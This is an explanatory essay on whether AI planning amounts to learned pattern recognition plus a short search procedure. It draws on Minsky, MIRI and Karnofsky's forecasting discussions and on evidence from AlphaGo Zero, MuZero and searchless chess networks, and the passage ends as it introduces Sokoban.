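# Is long-term planning pattern recognition with algorithms added? The evidence, and what it means for AI forecasts

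## What the question asks and where it came from

Planning means choosing actions by first working out where different sequences of actions would lead. People plan when they organise a wedding or run a company, and chess programs plan before each move. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on planning since the field's early years, but they still disagree about how complicated it is. Some think it is mostly learned pattern recognition, the sort of ability that lets a computer tell a cat from a dog, with a short procedure added. Others think a trained network can also learn to do the work of that procedure. A third group expects planning to need mechanisms that pattern recognition does not provide.

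### The parts of a plan

A household that has to leave its flat by the end of the month must give notice, hire a van, pack, clean and hand over the keys. The order matters because nobody can clean the floors properly until the furniture has gone, and the furniture can't go without a van. Hire firms run out of vans in the last week, so a household that does whatever looks most pressing each morning may discover on the 29th that it can't get one. If it had planned, it would have noticed the problem on the 5th, when vans were still available.

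The move illustrates several terms that recur throughout the debate. A *state* is how things stand at one moment, such as which boxes are full, how much money remains, and whether anyone has rung the van firm. An *action* is something the household can do to change the state. A *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict the result of an action. For the household, it is ordinary knowledge, such as knowing that a small van will need three trips. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Somebody who has moved ten times has a good policy and hardly needs to think. With three weeks to go, she nearly always hires the van first. A *value estimate* is a prediction of how well things will turn out from a given situation ("half the kitchen packed and eight days left, we'll be fine").

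*Search* is an explicit procedure that generates possible action sequences, evaluates them and keeps the best. The household could search on paper by listing several orders for the tasks, following each through to moving day and crossing out any that would leave a sofa on the pavement.

In symbols, *s* is a state and *a* is an action. The policy is π(*a* | *s*), the value estimate is V(*s*), and the world model takes *s* and *a* and returns a predicted next state *s′*. The shallowest search tries each action once in the model and picks the one whose *s′* has the highest V. A deeper search keeps applying the model from every *s′* and the states that follow, and computes V only for the last state in each sequence.

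The policy, the value estimate and the world model each take in a situation (the world model also takes an action) and return an answer, which is the kind of job people already train networks to do. Search works differently, but it takes only a few lines to describe. This is the main reason anyone suspects that planning might be pattern recognition with a little added.

### Why trying everything fails

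If a planner has *b* actions to choose from at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it faces *b*^*d* sequences. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn. If each player's turn counts as one move, looking ten moves ahead means considering 35^10 sequences, or about 2.8 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 32 days to choose one move. Looking twenty moves ahead squares the number of sequences, and the same computer would need about 240 trillion years.

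Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made this point early. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10^40 move choices, and chess about 10^120. Even a parallel computer made from every particle in the galaxy, he wrote, would take impossibly long to finish the chess calculation. He concluded that better hardware alone would not solve such problems, and that a program must use what it knows in advance to guide its trials.

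The policy and the value estimate are two ways of supplying that knowledge. Suppose a policy picks out three moves per turn as worth considering. Looking ten moves ahead then means searching 3^10, or 59,049, sequences. If a value estimate can also judge positions well enough for the program to stop after four moves, only 81 positions are left to judge, few enough to check by hand. These figures are invented and make the method look better than it is, because a real policy may leave out the winning move, and then the search fails however much computing follows. They still show that search is hopeless when judgement is poor and that little of it is needed when judgement is very good.

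Planning is also easier in chess than in a house move. The rules of chess list every legal action and its exact effect, which gives the programmer a perfect world model. A household planning a move has no such list. Somebody has to think of borrowing a neighbour's garage before anyone can evaluate the idea, and the prediction that the neighbour will agree may be wrong. Anyone who argues that planning is simple because chess programs are simple has to explain where the list of actions and the predictions come from in a house move.

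### What has to count as pattern recognition

Any computation can be called pattern recognition if the term is defined broadly enough. A program that plays out every continuation of a chess endgame to the end and reports that White wins could be described as recognising the pattern "positions that White wins". If that description is fair, planning is pattern recognition by definition, and no experiment could test the claim.

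Minsky discussed a similar difficulty. He took a pattern to be a set of objects that one can usefully treat alike, and he granted that the most useful sets for a problem solver are defined by outcomes, such as all the objects that one could transform into the desired result. But a program needs the classification to decide whether an attempt is worth making, so a test that depends on the attempt's outcome comes too late. In practice, he wrote, programs have to use approximations and accept some risk of error.

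A testable version of the question includes that restriction by defining pattern recognition as a mapping from input to output that is learned from examples and applied in one pass with a fixed number of computing steps. "Learned from examples" rules out a book of hand-written instructions. The fixed number of steps rules out a loop that runs until it finds an answer, and therefore the endgame program.

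Under this definition, a network that takes in a chess board once and outputs a move is doing pattern recognition, however strong its play. A program that calls the same network ten thousand times while it explores continuations is doing pattern recognition ten thousand times, plus something else. Language models are harder to classify. They produce each word (or fragment of a word) in one pass, but they can also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate text before the answer that the model can read back as it continues. The number of steps then grows with the length of the text, so producing a single word counts as pattern recognition but producing the whole worked answer does not. The definition makes it possible to check which side of the line a given process is on, though some readers will think the line is in an odd place.

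"Complicated" can refer to how long a procedure is or how long it takes to run. A search procedure can take a page to write down and a month to run. People who call planning simple usually mean that little would have to be invented, and a long running time does not refute that. Their case is weaker, though, if the one-page procedure never works outside board games in any practical amount of running time, because it would then be of little use as a shortcut.

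### Three views

The labels that follow are only for convenience, and plenty of researchers hold some mixture of the positions.

On the *decomposition view*, planning is pattern recognition plus a short added algorithm. Learned policies and value estimates supply the judgement, and the added algorithm is a simple search. Once the judgement is good enough, adding planning takes only modest engineering. Evidence against this view would be a system that has excellent judgement about single steps and a sound search procedure but keeps failing at long tasks, however much extra training and computing its builders give it.

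Supporters of the *absorption view* think a trained network can itself do what the added algorithm does. One route is *amortised planning*, which means training a network to output directly what a search would have found, so that the searching is done during training and not at every decision. Their view would be harder to defend if such networks did well on problems like their training examples but failed, at every size tried, on problems that required looking further ahead, while an ordinary search solved them.

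The *separate-capacity view* is that planning needs substantial parts that pattern recognition does not supply, such as a world model that stays reliable in unfamiliar situations or a way to invent useful subgoals. If so, progress in pattern recognition is weak evidence of progress in planning. A trained network that planned well over long and unfamiliar tasks while running in a short, general-purpose loop would be evidence against the view. A defender could answer that the missing parts must have formed inside the network during training, but would then be conceding most of the absorption view.

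Much of the disagreement is about the world model, even when both sides accept the same account of how search works. People who think planning decomposes into pattern recognition and algorithms regard the world model as another learned mapping, so they see no need for a further component. Those who think planning is a separate capacity doubt that a mapping learned from past cases will keep giving sound predictions when a planner chains many of them together in a situation nobody has met before.

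### Where the question came from

It is hard to name a first author for the question, because its ingredients are as old as the field. Minsky sorted the problems of AI into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search came first in his scheme, and the next three were ways of making it affordable. Pattern recognition would restrict a program's methods to the attempts they suit, and learning would steer the search by earlier experience. Planning would replace the original search with a much smaller one, after some analysis of the situation. (The household does something of the kind when it first settles the week for packing and the day for the van, and only afterwards worries about individual boxes.)

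Minsky's view can be read either way. His description of planning as a smaller search sounds like the decomposition view, but he put planning and pattern recognition under separate headings and doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce an efficient general problem solver. He expected a variety of mechanisms arranged in hierarchies. His doubt carries limited weight today because he was writing about the programs of 1960, and his example of a simple mechanism was hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help.

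Ten years later, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, told their military funders that they could no longer separate programs cleanly into parts such as pattern recognition, tree search, learning and planning. Their example came from a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand. A low-level vision program follows a line that gradually fades. The fading suggests that the surface is shiny and the line is only a reflection. This helps to identify the object, which may in turn change the whole strategy for handling it. If a visual detail can overturn a plan midway, judgement and search may be less separable than the decomposition view requires. However, Minsky and Papert were describing hand-written programs, and it is an open question how far the lesson applies to trained ones.

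The issue also came up in early arguments about AI risk. On 27 October 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, discussed its strategy with three outsiders. One passage in the transcript that MIRI (2014) released concerns software that infers what a person wants from watching what the person does. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, gave the example of a program that learns a driver's preferences about bumpy and slippery roads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, asked about sub-goals and tactics. Steinhardt replied that the field was not doing those yet and that inferring them was "a really hard problem". (The wording may not be exact, since MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript.)

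Steinhardt was talking about inferring a plan from somebody else's behaviour, which is a different task from making one, so his remark is little evidence of how hard planning itself is. In the more relevant exchange that followed, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had never heard of video games watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.* To see that the player wants to survive, he said, the AI must solve two problems. It must first form the concept of survival, and it must also notice that jumping on one creature and dodging another have the same consequence. Steinhardt thought that inferring the player's aim looked like a matter of learning about the world. Their disagreement over whether this takes a further ingredient or just more learning is a small version of the present dispute.

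The group also briefly discussed whether a planner can work in pieces. Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, observed that a map program can work out a route, forget it, and work it out again a mile later without much trouble. Yudkowsky answered that long plans have to be coherent, and that building a 747 differs from driving across town because the wing constrains the rest of the aircraft.

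Holden Karnofsky, who was at the same meeting and helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, later wrote about a more general form of the question in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He distinguished "intellectual functions" from "underlying algorithms". Functions are activities as people ordinarily describe them, such as studying physics or writing a memo. Algorithms are the specific mechanical operations on raw data that perform those functions. Many of the people he spoke to assumed that each function needs its own algorithm, so a machine scientist would need one method for reading the literature and a fundamentally different one for spotting important questions. Others suspected that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with minor changes, and that AI might do the same.

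Karnofsky judged that the neuroscience and AI research of the time were compatible with both ideas. He thought most past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, while recent progress gave more support to general ones. His distinction fits planning well, because planning is certainly a function and the dispute is over whether it needs much of an algorithm of its own. He also reported a lesson from his technical advisers, including Steinhardt and Amodei, that creative problem solving stops being a major challenge once a system has a strong model of the problem and of how to evaluate solutions. This applies the decomposition view's reasoning to creativity, though a sceptic will reply that getting the strong model is the hard part.

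He drew the distinction to forecast AI, and the answer matters most in practice for such forecasts. If planning is learned judgement plus a page of code, a forecaster can treat progress in judgement as progress towards systems that carry out long projects. If networks learn to do the search themselves, such systems could arrive through ordinary training, without anyone setting out to build a planner. If planning needs separate parts, somebody still has to discover them, and it is difficult to predict when that will happen. Karnofsky wrote that a larger and more diverse list of unsolved core problems could have made him much less confident that transformative AI might come within twenty years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence is too thin to pin down "AI timelines", meaning the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Knowing what planning requires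 would help a forecaster decide how much to infer about long tasks from rising scores on short ones, though it would not produce a date either.

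## The view that planning is learned judgement plus a short search procedure

The best evidence that planning is learned judgement plus search comes from programs that play board games. Their builders made the judgement and the search as separate pieces of software, so they can remove or improve either one and measure how the play changes, which nobody can do with a human planner.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

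In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained only on games against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

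AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. In one pass, the network turns a board position into a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value estimate, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The rules of Go, like those of chess, serve as a perfect world model.

The search is a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't contain. The program runs the network once on that position and stores the results. It then goes back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. After a set number of simulations (1,600 per move during training, taking about 0.4 seconds), the program chooses a move according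 to the visit counts. In competitive play it takes the move with the most visits.

What remains is how a simulation picks its way down the tree. In position *s*, it takes the move *a* with the highest score on this rule:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average value that earlier simulations found after playing *a* in *s*. The rest is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited so far. *P*(*s*,*a*) is the *prior*, the probability the network gave the move before any searching. *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of visits to that move, *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the bonus counts. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus and slightly raises the bonus of every other move. The choice of move depends mostly on the priors early in the search and on the averages later.

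Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, even though B is the better move. Visiting A returns a value of 0.2, and visiting B returns 0.6. For simplicity, assume these values are the same on every visit, although in a real search they would change as the tree grew deeper. Let *c* be 1, set *Q* = 0 for unvisited moves, and break the first tie in favour of the higher prior.

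| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie) |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.200 | A |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.447 | A |
| 7 | 0.480 | 0.490 | B |
| 8 | 0.502 | 0.865 | B |
| 13 | 0.596 | 0.699 | B |
| 18 | 0.671 | 0.669 | A |

The first six simulations all go to A. At the seventh, A scores 0.2 + 0.8 × √6 / 7, or 0.480, while B scores 0 + 0.2 × √6 / 1, or 0.490, so the search tries B. This raises B's average value from 0 to 0.6, and its score rises sharply. B takes every simulation from the seventh to the thirteenth, which leaves it with seven visits to A's six. A program that stopped there would play B, even though its network had given B a probability of 0.2. A isn't visited again until the eighteenth simulation.

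The search needed few simulations to correct the bad hunch because the hunch wasn't very bad. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01, it would have run about 580 simulations before first visiting B. With a few hundred moves to choose from and several turns to look ahead, correcting errors of that size could take more simulations than is practical.

### How the search trains the network

DeepMind also used the visit counts to train the network. In the example, the search gave A 6 of 13 visits and B 7 of 13, or 46% and 54%. These shares become the training target for that position, and training adjusts the network so that its next answer lies closer to 46 and 54 than to 80 and 20. The final result of the game is the target for the value estimate. Writing *t*(*a*) for a move's share of the visits, *p*(*a*) for the network's probability, *v* for its predicted result and *z* for the actual one (+1 or −1),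 training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *t*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings inside the network. For the two moves above, the second part starts at 0.97 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, when the network's probabilities equal the shares of visits.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves because they start from better estimates. Those moves become the network's next training targets. AlphaGo Zero repeated this loop for three days and 4.9 million games, and a larger version ran for 40 days and 29 million games. The training is a form of amortised planning, but the finished program still searches, guided by the trained network.

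Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it *expert iteration*. A fast network (the apprentice) learns to imitate a slow tree search (the expert), then helps to build a stronger expert. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and measured the stages separately.

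Their first expert searched without a network, running 10,000 simulations per move and judging positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. An apprentice trained on its choices won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. Anthony and colleagues then put the apprentice inside the search, and the combination beat the original expert in 97% of games, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations without a network gave a win rate of only 56%, so in this setting better judgement helped far more than extra searching.

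### What judgement and search each contribute

DeepMind rated its Go programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Its neural network alone, which plays its most probable move without looking ahead, reached 3,055. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and an earlier version that beat the European champion Fan Hui was rated 3,144.

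The raw network was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional champion, so pattern recognition in the strict sense is enough to play Go at a high level. But search adds another 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the raw network about one win in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody has played enough games to check. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which would leave the raw network well below them. If "pattern recognition with algorithms added" suggests that the added part hardly matters, the Go results contradict it. They fit the more careful claim that the search procedure is short and that its strength depends on the judgement it works with.

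A further experiment by Silver and colleagues supports that claim more directly. They trained four networks of different designs on the same set of games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the older design with a residual network, a type that had already worked well in image recognition, raised playing strength by more than 600 points. Merging the policy and the value estimate into one network added about 600 more, partly because the merged network ran faster. An advance in image recognition had therefore made a planner stronger without a new planning method. AlphaGo Zero's search was simpler than that of the earlier versions, which had also played out games to the end with a fast, rough policy.

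In the same training run, however, AlphaGo Zero mastered *ladders* only late, after many subtler ideas. A ladder in Go is a chase in which one player keeps threatening a group of stones and the other keeps escaping, sometimes right across the board. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, because each step is forced and they can trace the sequence with a finger. This suggests that learned judgement suits long chains of simple steps less well than it suits shapes, although the program did eventually learn ladders.

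The method also worked in other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. The researchers trained separate copies for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost the same settings for each. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program full of hand-written chess knowledge, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, a champion shogi program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong.

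AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero could search a much smaller tree because its network was very good at picking out the few lines worth following. It didn't necessarily do less arithmetic, since running a deep network on a position takes far more computation than applying Stockfish's formula.

### A program that learns its own world model

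AlphaZero was still given the rules, so its success doesn't settle whether a program can learn its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) addresses this question with a program named MuZero.

MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called its *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and any points the action should earn. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate. The tree search works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that it uses the second function where AlphaZero applies the rules of the game.

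To train these functions, the researchers take a stretch of real play and feed its actions into the second function one at a time, for five steps. At each step they compare the predicted points with the points the program earned, the predicted policy with the result of the search at that moment, and the predicted value with how the game later went. The hidden state only has to support predictions that matter for choosing actions, so it needn't look like a board or a screen, and the network needn't represent details such as the colour of the background.

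MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times longer than in training, its learned model still worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect one. MuZero also beat the best earlier program, which did no searching, in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

Search mattered much less in the video games. Scores rose slightly with the number of simulations and levelled off at around 100, and MuZero already played well when it followed its policy without searching. The researchers suspected that its model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. Even so, MuZero is good evidence that a world model can be one more learned mapping, at least where the rules stay the same throughout training.

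### When search helps, and how deep it has to go

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines what search contributes to MuZero. It gives the whole search procedure in 26 lines of pseudocode, although some lines refer to equations given elsewhere and a fast version takes more engineering. That length is a fair measure of how little, on this view, has to be added to learned judgement.

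They trained MuZero on eight tasks, then switched off its search and let the trained network act alone. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero.

| Task | What it involves | Score with search switched off after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | Atari game about rescuing miners | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | Small maze game with ghosts | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | Making a simulated animal run | 94.8 |
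| Ms. Pacman | Atari maze game | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | Pushing boxes onto targets | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | Making a simulated body stand up | 87.7 |
| Go, 9 by 9 board | Smaller version of Go | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | Swinging up and balancing a two-part pendulum | 32.6 |

The median is 90.3, so on most of these tasks the trained network did almost as well without search. But search had mattered a great deal during training. A variant that never looked more than one step ahead, in training or afterwards, had a median of only 46.7. During training, search gave the network better targets to imitate and steered the program into more instructive situations. Supporters of the absorption view can also cite these results, along with chess networks that researchers have since trained to play strongly with no search at all. In Go and Acrobot, however, removing the search made performance much worse.

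Hamrick and colleagues also limited how far ahead the search could look during training. A limit of two steps produced reasonable policies in most tasks, even in Sokoban and Go, which people usually regard as tests of planning. Deeper search still helped in Sokoban, Ms. Pacman, Acrobot and, very consistently, Go, but it made the results worse in Minipacman. The researchers cautiously concluded that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, which leaves open whether planning in general is mostly shallow.

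Two of their other experiments fit the decomposition view less well. In one, they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move at each depth and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when they gave the search a perfect simulator of the task. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one whose result has the highest value. That did much worse than following the policy with no search. The researchers suggested that the value estimate is unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes, because training seldom covers the positions they lead to, which the tree search had avoided.

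A builder therefore can't attach any sound search to any well-trained network and expect the result to plan. The two have to suit each other, as they do in MuZero because the network was trained with the search. Minsky and Papert found a stronger version of this problem in their own programs in 1970. The search procedure is still short, but adding it to a network is harder than "just add search" suggests.

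In the other experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, more search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, then scores fell sharply as the model's errors built up. With a perfect simulator, search helped more, especially agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new kind of maze. Search therefore made up for little of the loss when the network's judgement didn't carry over, even with a perfect world model. The researchers added that if the judgement does carry over, it is unclear whether the program needs a world model at all to cope with new situations.

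### What the games supply

The main objection to all this evidence is that board games, unlike a house move, have fixed rules, a short list of actions and an indisputable score. A household may not even agree on whether a cheap move that damaged the piano went well. Silver and colleagues openly listed the knowledge they had built into AlphaGo Zero, which included the rules, the legal moves in every position, the scoring system and the symmetries of the board.

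MuZero is a fairly good answer to the part about rules. It learned the effects of moves from play and matched a program that had the rules from the start. It also learned which moves are possible later in a line of play and what happens after a game has ended, though it still receives the list of legal options for the move it is about to make. But it needed a lot of practice. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames for each game, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A second version, which went back over its old games with newer networks, needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and still scored far above human testers on most games. People get much less practice at moving house, since few do it more than a dozen times and a family can't practise on a flat it hasn't yet rented.

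MuZero is a weak answer to the objection as it applies to actions, because people had defined the possible moves before any learning began. The Atari console allows 18 actions, and Go allows one move for each empty point, plus a pass.

MuZero also depends on a score from its environment, and it does badly when points are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must get past ladders, ropes and a rolling skull before earning any points. MuZero scored 0, while human testers averaged 4,753 and two earlier programs that do no searching scored 2,061 and 2,500. It also scored 0 in *Pitfall*, where the testers averaged 6,464. This is probably because search can only choose between outcomes if the network gives them different values. If early attempts all end with no points, the value estimates settle near zero everywhere, and even a longer search can't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

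MuZero is also limited in handling chance and hidden information. Its learned model predicts a single outcome for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues noted that their method didn't directly address games such as poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions successors to MuZero for settings with chance events, for complicated sets of actions and for learning from less experience. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites one that controls video compression, which is a practical task, but one where a computer can still measure the result exactly.

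A supporter of the decomposition view can reply that the missing items are also matters of judgement. A policy trained on many house moves could suggest borrowing a garage, and a learned value estimate could judge whether the move went well. Some researchers have tried adding tree search to language models, which can at least propose actions that nobody listed in advance. The reply may be right, but results from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero can't confirm it, because the designers of those systems supplied the possible actions and the definition of winning.

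## The view that a trained network can absorb the search

Hamrick and colleagues found that a trained MuZero did almost as well on most tasks with its search switched off. Supporters of the absorption view think that trained networks can replace much more of the search. A search maps situations to actions, and a large network with enough examples may be able to learn that mapping. The network needn't follow every line that the search would. Thousands of lines in a chess position may fail for one reason, such as an exposed king, and a network that has learned to spot the reason can reject them all at once. If this view is right, the short algorithm in the decomposition view is mostly a training aid.

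### Paying for the search in advance

The training examples for amortised planning come from running a slow planner on a great many situations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and evaluated them with Stockfish 16, a later version of the engine that AlphaZero beat.

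A network can most simply be trained to copy the planner's best move, but this discards the planner's information about the other moves. It can also be trained on the planner's value estimate for the position, or on a separate estimate for each legal move. Ruoss and colleagues compared all three and chose the last for their main networks, which gave them 15.3 billion estimates to learn from. In a test with small networks and equal numbers of games, training on per-move estimates beat best-move training by about 490 Elo points. About half of this lead disappeared when they equalised the amount of data.

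For each move, the network divides the range from 0% to 100% chance of winning into 128 bins and gives every bin a probability. Write P(*z* | *s*, *a*) for the probability of bin *z* when the position is *s* and the move is *a*. The target *q*(*z*) puts most of its weight on the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate and a little on the neighbouring bins. Training reduces

− Σ *q*(*z*) log P(*z* | *s*, *a*)

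To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value, Σ *z* · P(*z* | *s*, *a*). It never generates the opponent's replies.

Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single machine about 24 years. Once trained, the largest network needed 57 milliseconds per position on average, while Stockfish needed about 1,525 to judge every legal move in the same way. At that rate, the network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took, not counting training. The network saves much less time compared with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, which took 116 milliseconds with a search of 400 simulations and played far better.

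A search can usually improve its answer with more time, but a one-pass network can't spend longer on a hard position. The network is also harder to adapt when the scoring rule changes, because it needs new training examples, while the search only has to be run again. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) measured the trade-off between the two approaches on 103 simulated control tasks. Their planner tries hundreds of action sequences in a learned world model at every step, and a small network learned to copy its choices.

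| Group of tasks | Planner's score | Network's score | Network's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (movement and handling) | 820 points | 623 points | 17 times |
| Meta-World (handling objects) | 84% success | 87% success | 11 times |
| MyoSuite (simulated muscles) | 40% success | 35% success | 10 times |
| ManiSkill2 (robotic handling) | 65% success | 19% success | 4 times |

The error margins are wide, especially for ManiSkill2, but copying the planner evidently reduced performance hardly at all on some tasks and a great deal on others. The network couldn't recover once it reached situations that the planner's demonstrations didn't cover, so Goh and colleagues added a detector that calls the planner in unfamiliar situations. The combination ran up to four times faster than the planner alone and lost less than 10% of its performance in three of the four groups.

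### How well the chess networks play

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament between their networks and several engines, and tested them on 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program played the whole winning sequence.

| Program | Searches while playing? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
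| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value estimate only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value estimate only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with its search. The network can't have memorized the solutions, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. But it was rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data, so the Elo formula predicts that it would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Better labels might not have helped, because when the researchers gave Stockfish ten times as long to label each move, a small network trained on those labels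 solved no more puzzles.

The label "grandmaster" is based on a rating of 2,895, which the largest network earned in 174 fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that the gap may arise because people resign lost games that programs would play out, the two groups of opponents rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" and point out that nobody has tested such networks at the slow pace of serious tournament chess. Their caution seems justified, since most of the network's losses to programs were each caused by a single tactical blunder of the kind that a search prevents.

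Some of the other failures come from the network's input and training labels. The input is only the current board, so the network can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It can also play aimlessly in won positions. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate the same 100%, so the network may rate a mate in three and a mate in five equally, start one, and switch to the other on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish's move whenever the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from search.

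Unfamiliar starting positions caused more trouble. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, the smallest network's rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a milder effect for another network trained by imitation. That network followed the rules even in very strange positions. It adapted its strategy only partly to new variants, but against people on Lichess it played Fischer random chess nearly as well as ordinary chess.

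Newer networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters that reached 2,374 on Ruoss and colleagues' scale by playing its most probable move after one pass. This is pattern recognition in the strict sense, and it took about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. The improvement came largely from fitting the design to the geometry of the chessboard, which is a form of human knowledge about chess. People who want the strongest possible program still use search. Monroe and colleagues also put the network inside Leela's search, and the combination won several computer tournaments in fields that included Stockfish.

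### Whether the search has gone or only moved

All these networks learned from a program that searched. Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games in which an earlier Leela network examined 600 positions per move. Miłosz and colleagues state that every searchless chess network in this line of work imitates a stronger and slower teacher. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, describes Ruoss and colleagues' work as distilling a search-based algorithm. A critic can conclude that the search now happens when the training data is generated instead of during the game, and that nobody has shown how to do without it.

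The objection is correct about where the networks' skill came from, and this limits what they prove. Copying a planner requires a planner that already works, and nothing like Stockfish exists for a task such as moving house. Ruoss and colleagues also thought a copy was unlikely to do much better than the original. In MuZero, the experience the search produced helped about as much as the training targets it supplied. A variant with only the targets had a median score of 68.5 and one with only the experience had 66.7, against 100 for full MuZero.

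The objection doesn't weaken the claim that a finished system can do without search, wherever it learned its skill. Still, the absorption view would be much stronger if a network could acquire that skill without learning from a system that searches. Miłosz and colleagues partly tested this by training Monroe and colleagues' network further, through games against itself in which neither side searched. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced mates in four from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength held steady or rose slightly. But the extra training refined what the network had learned from search and added little new. It mostly promoted winning moves that the network already ranked second or third, and it recovered none to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

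### A network that learned without a teacher

Sokoban is a cleaner test. The player has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a marked square. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck there and the level is lost. A box pushed too early can also block the only way to another one. The effects of these mistakes may not appear until many moves later, which is why researchers use Sokoban to test planning.

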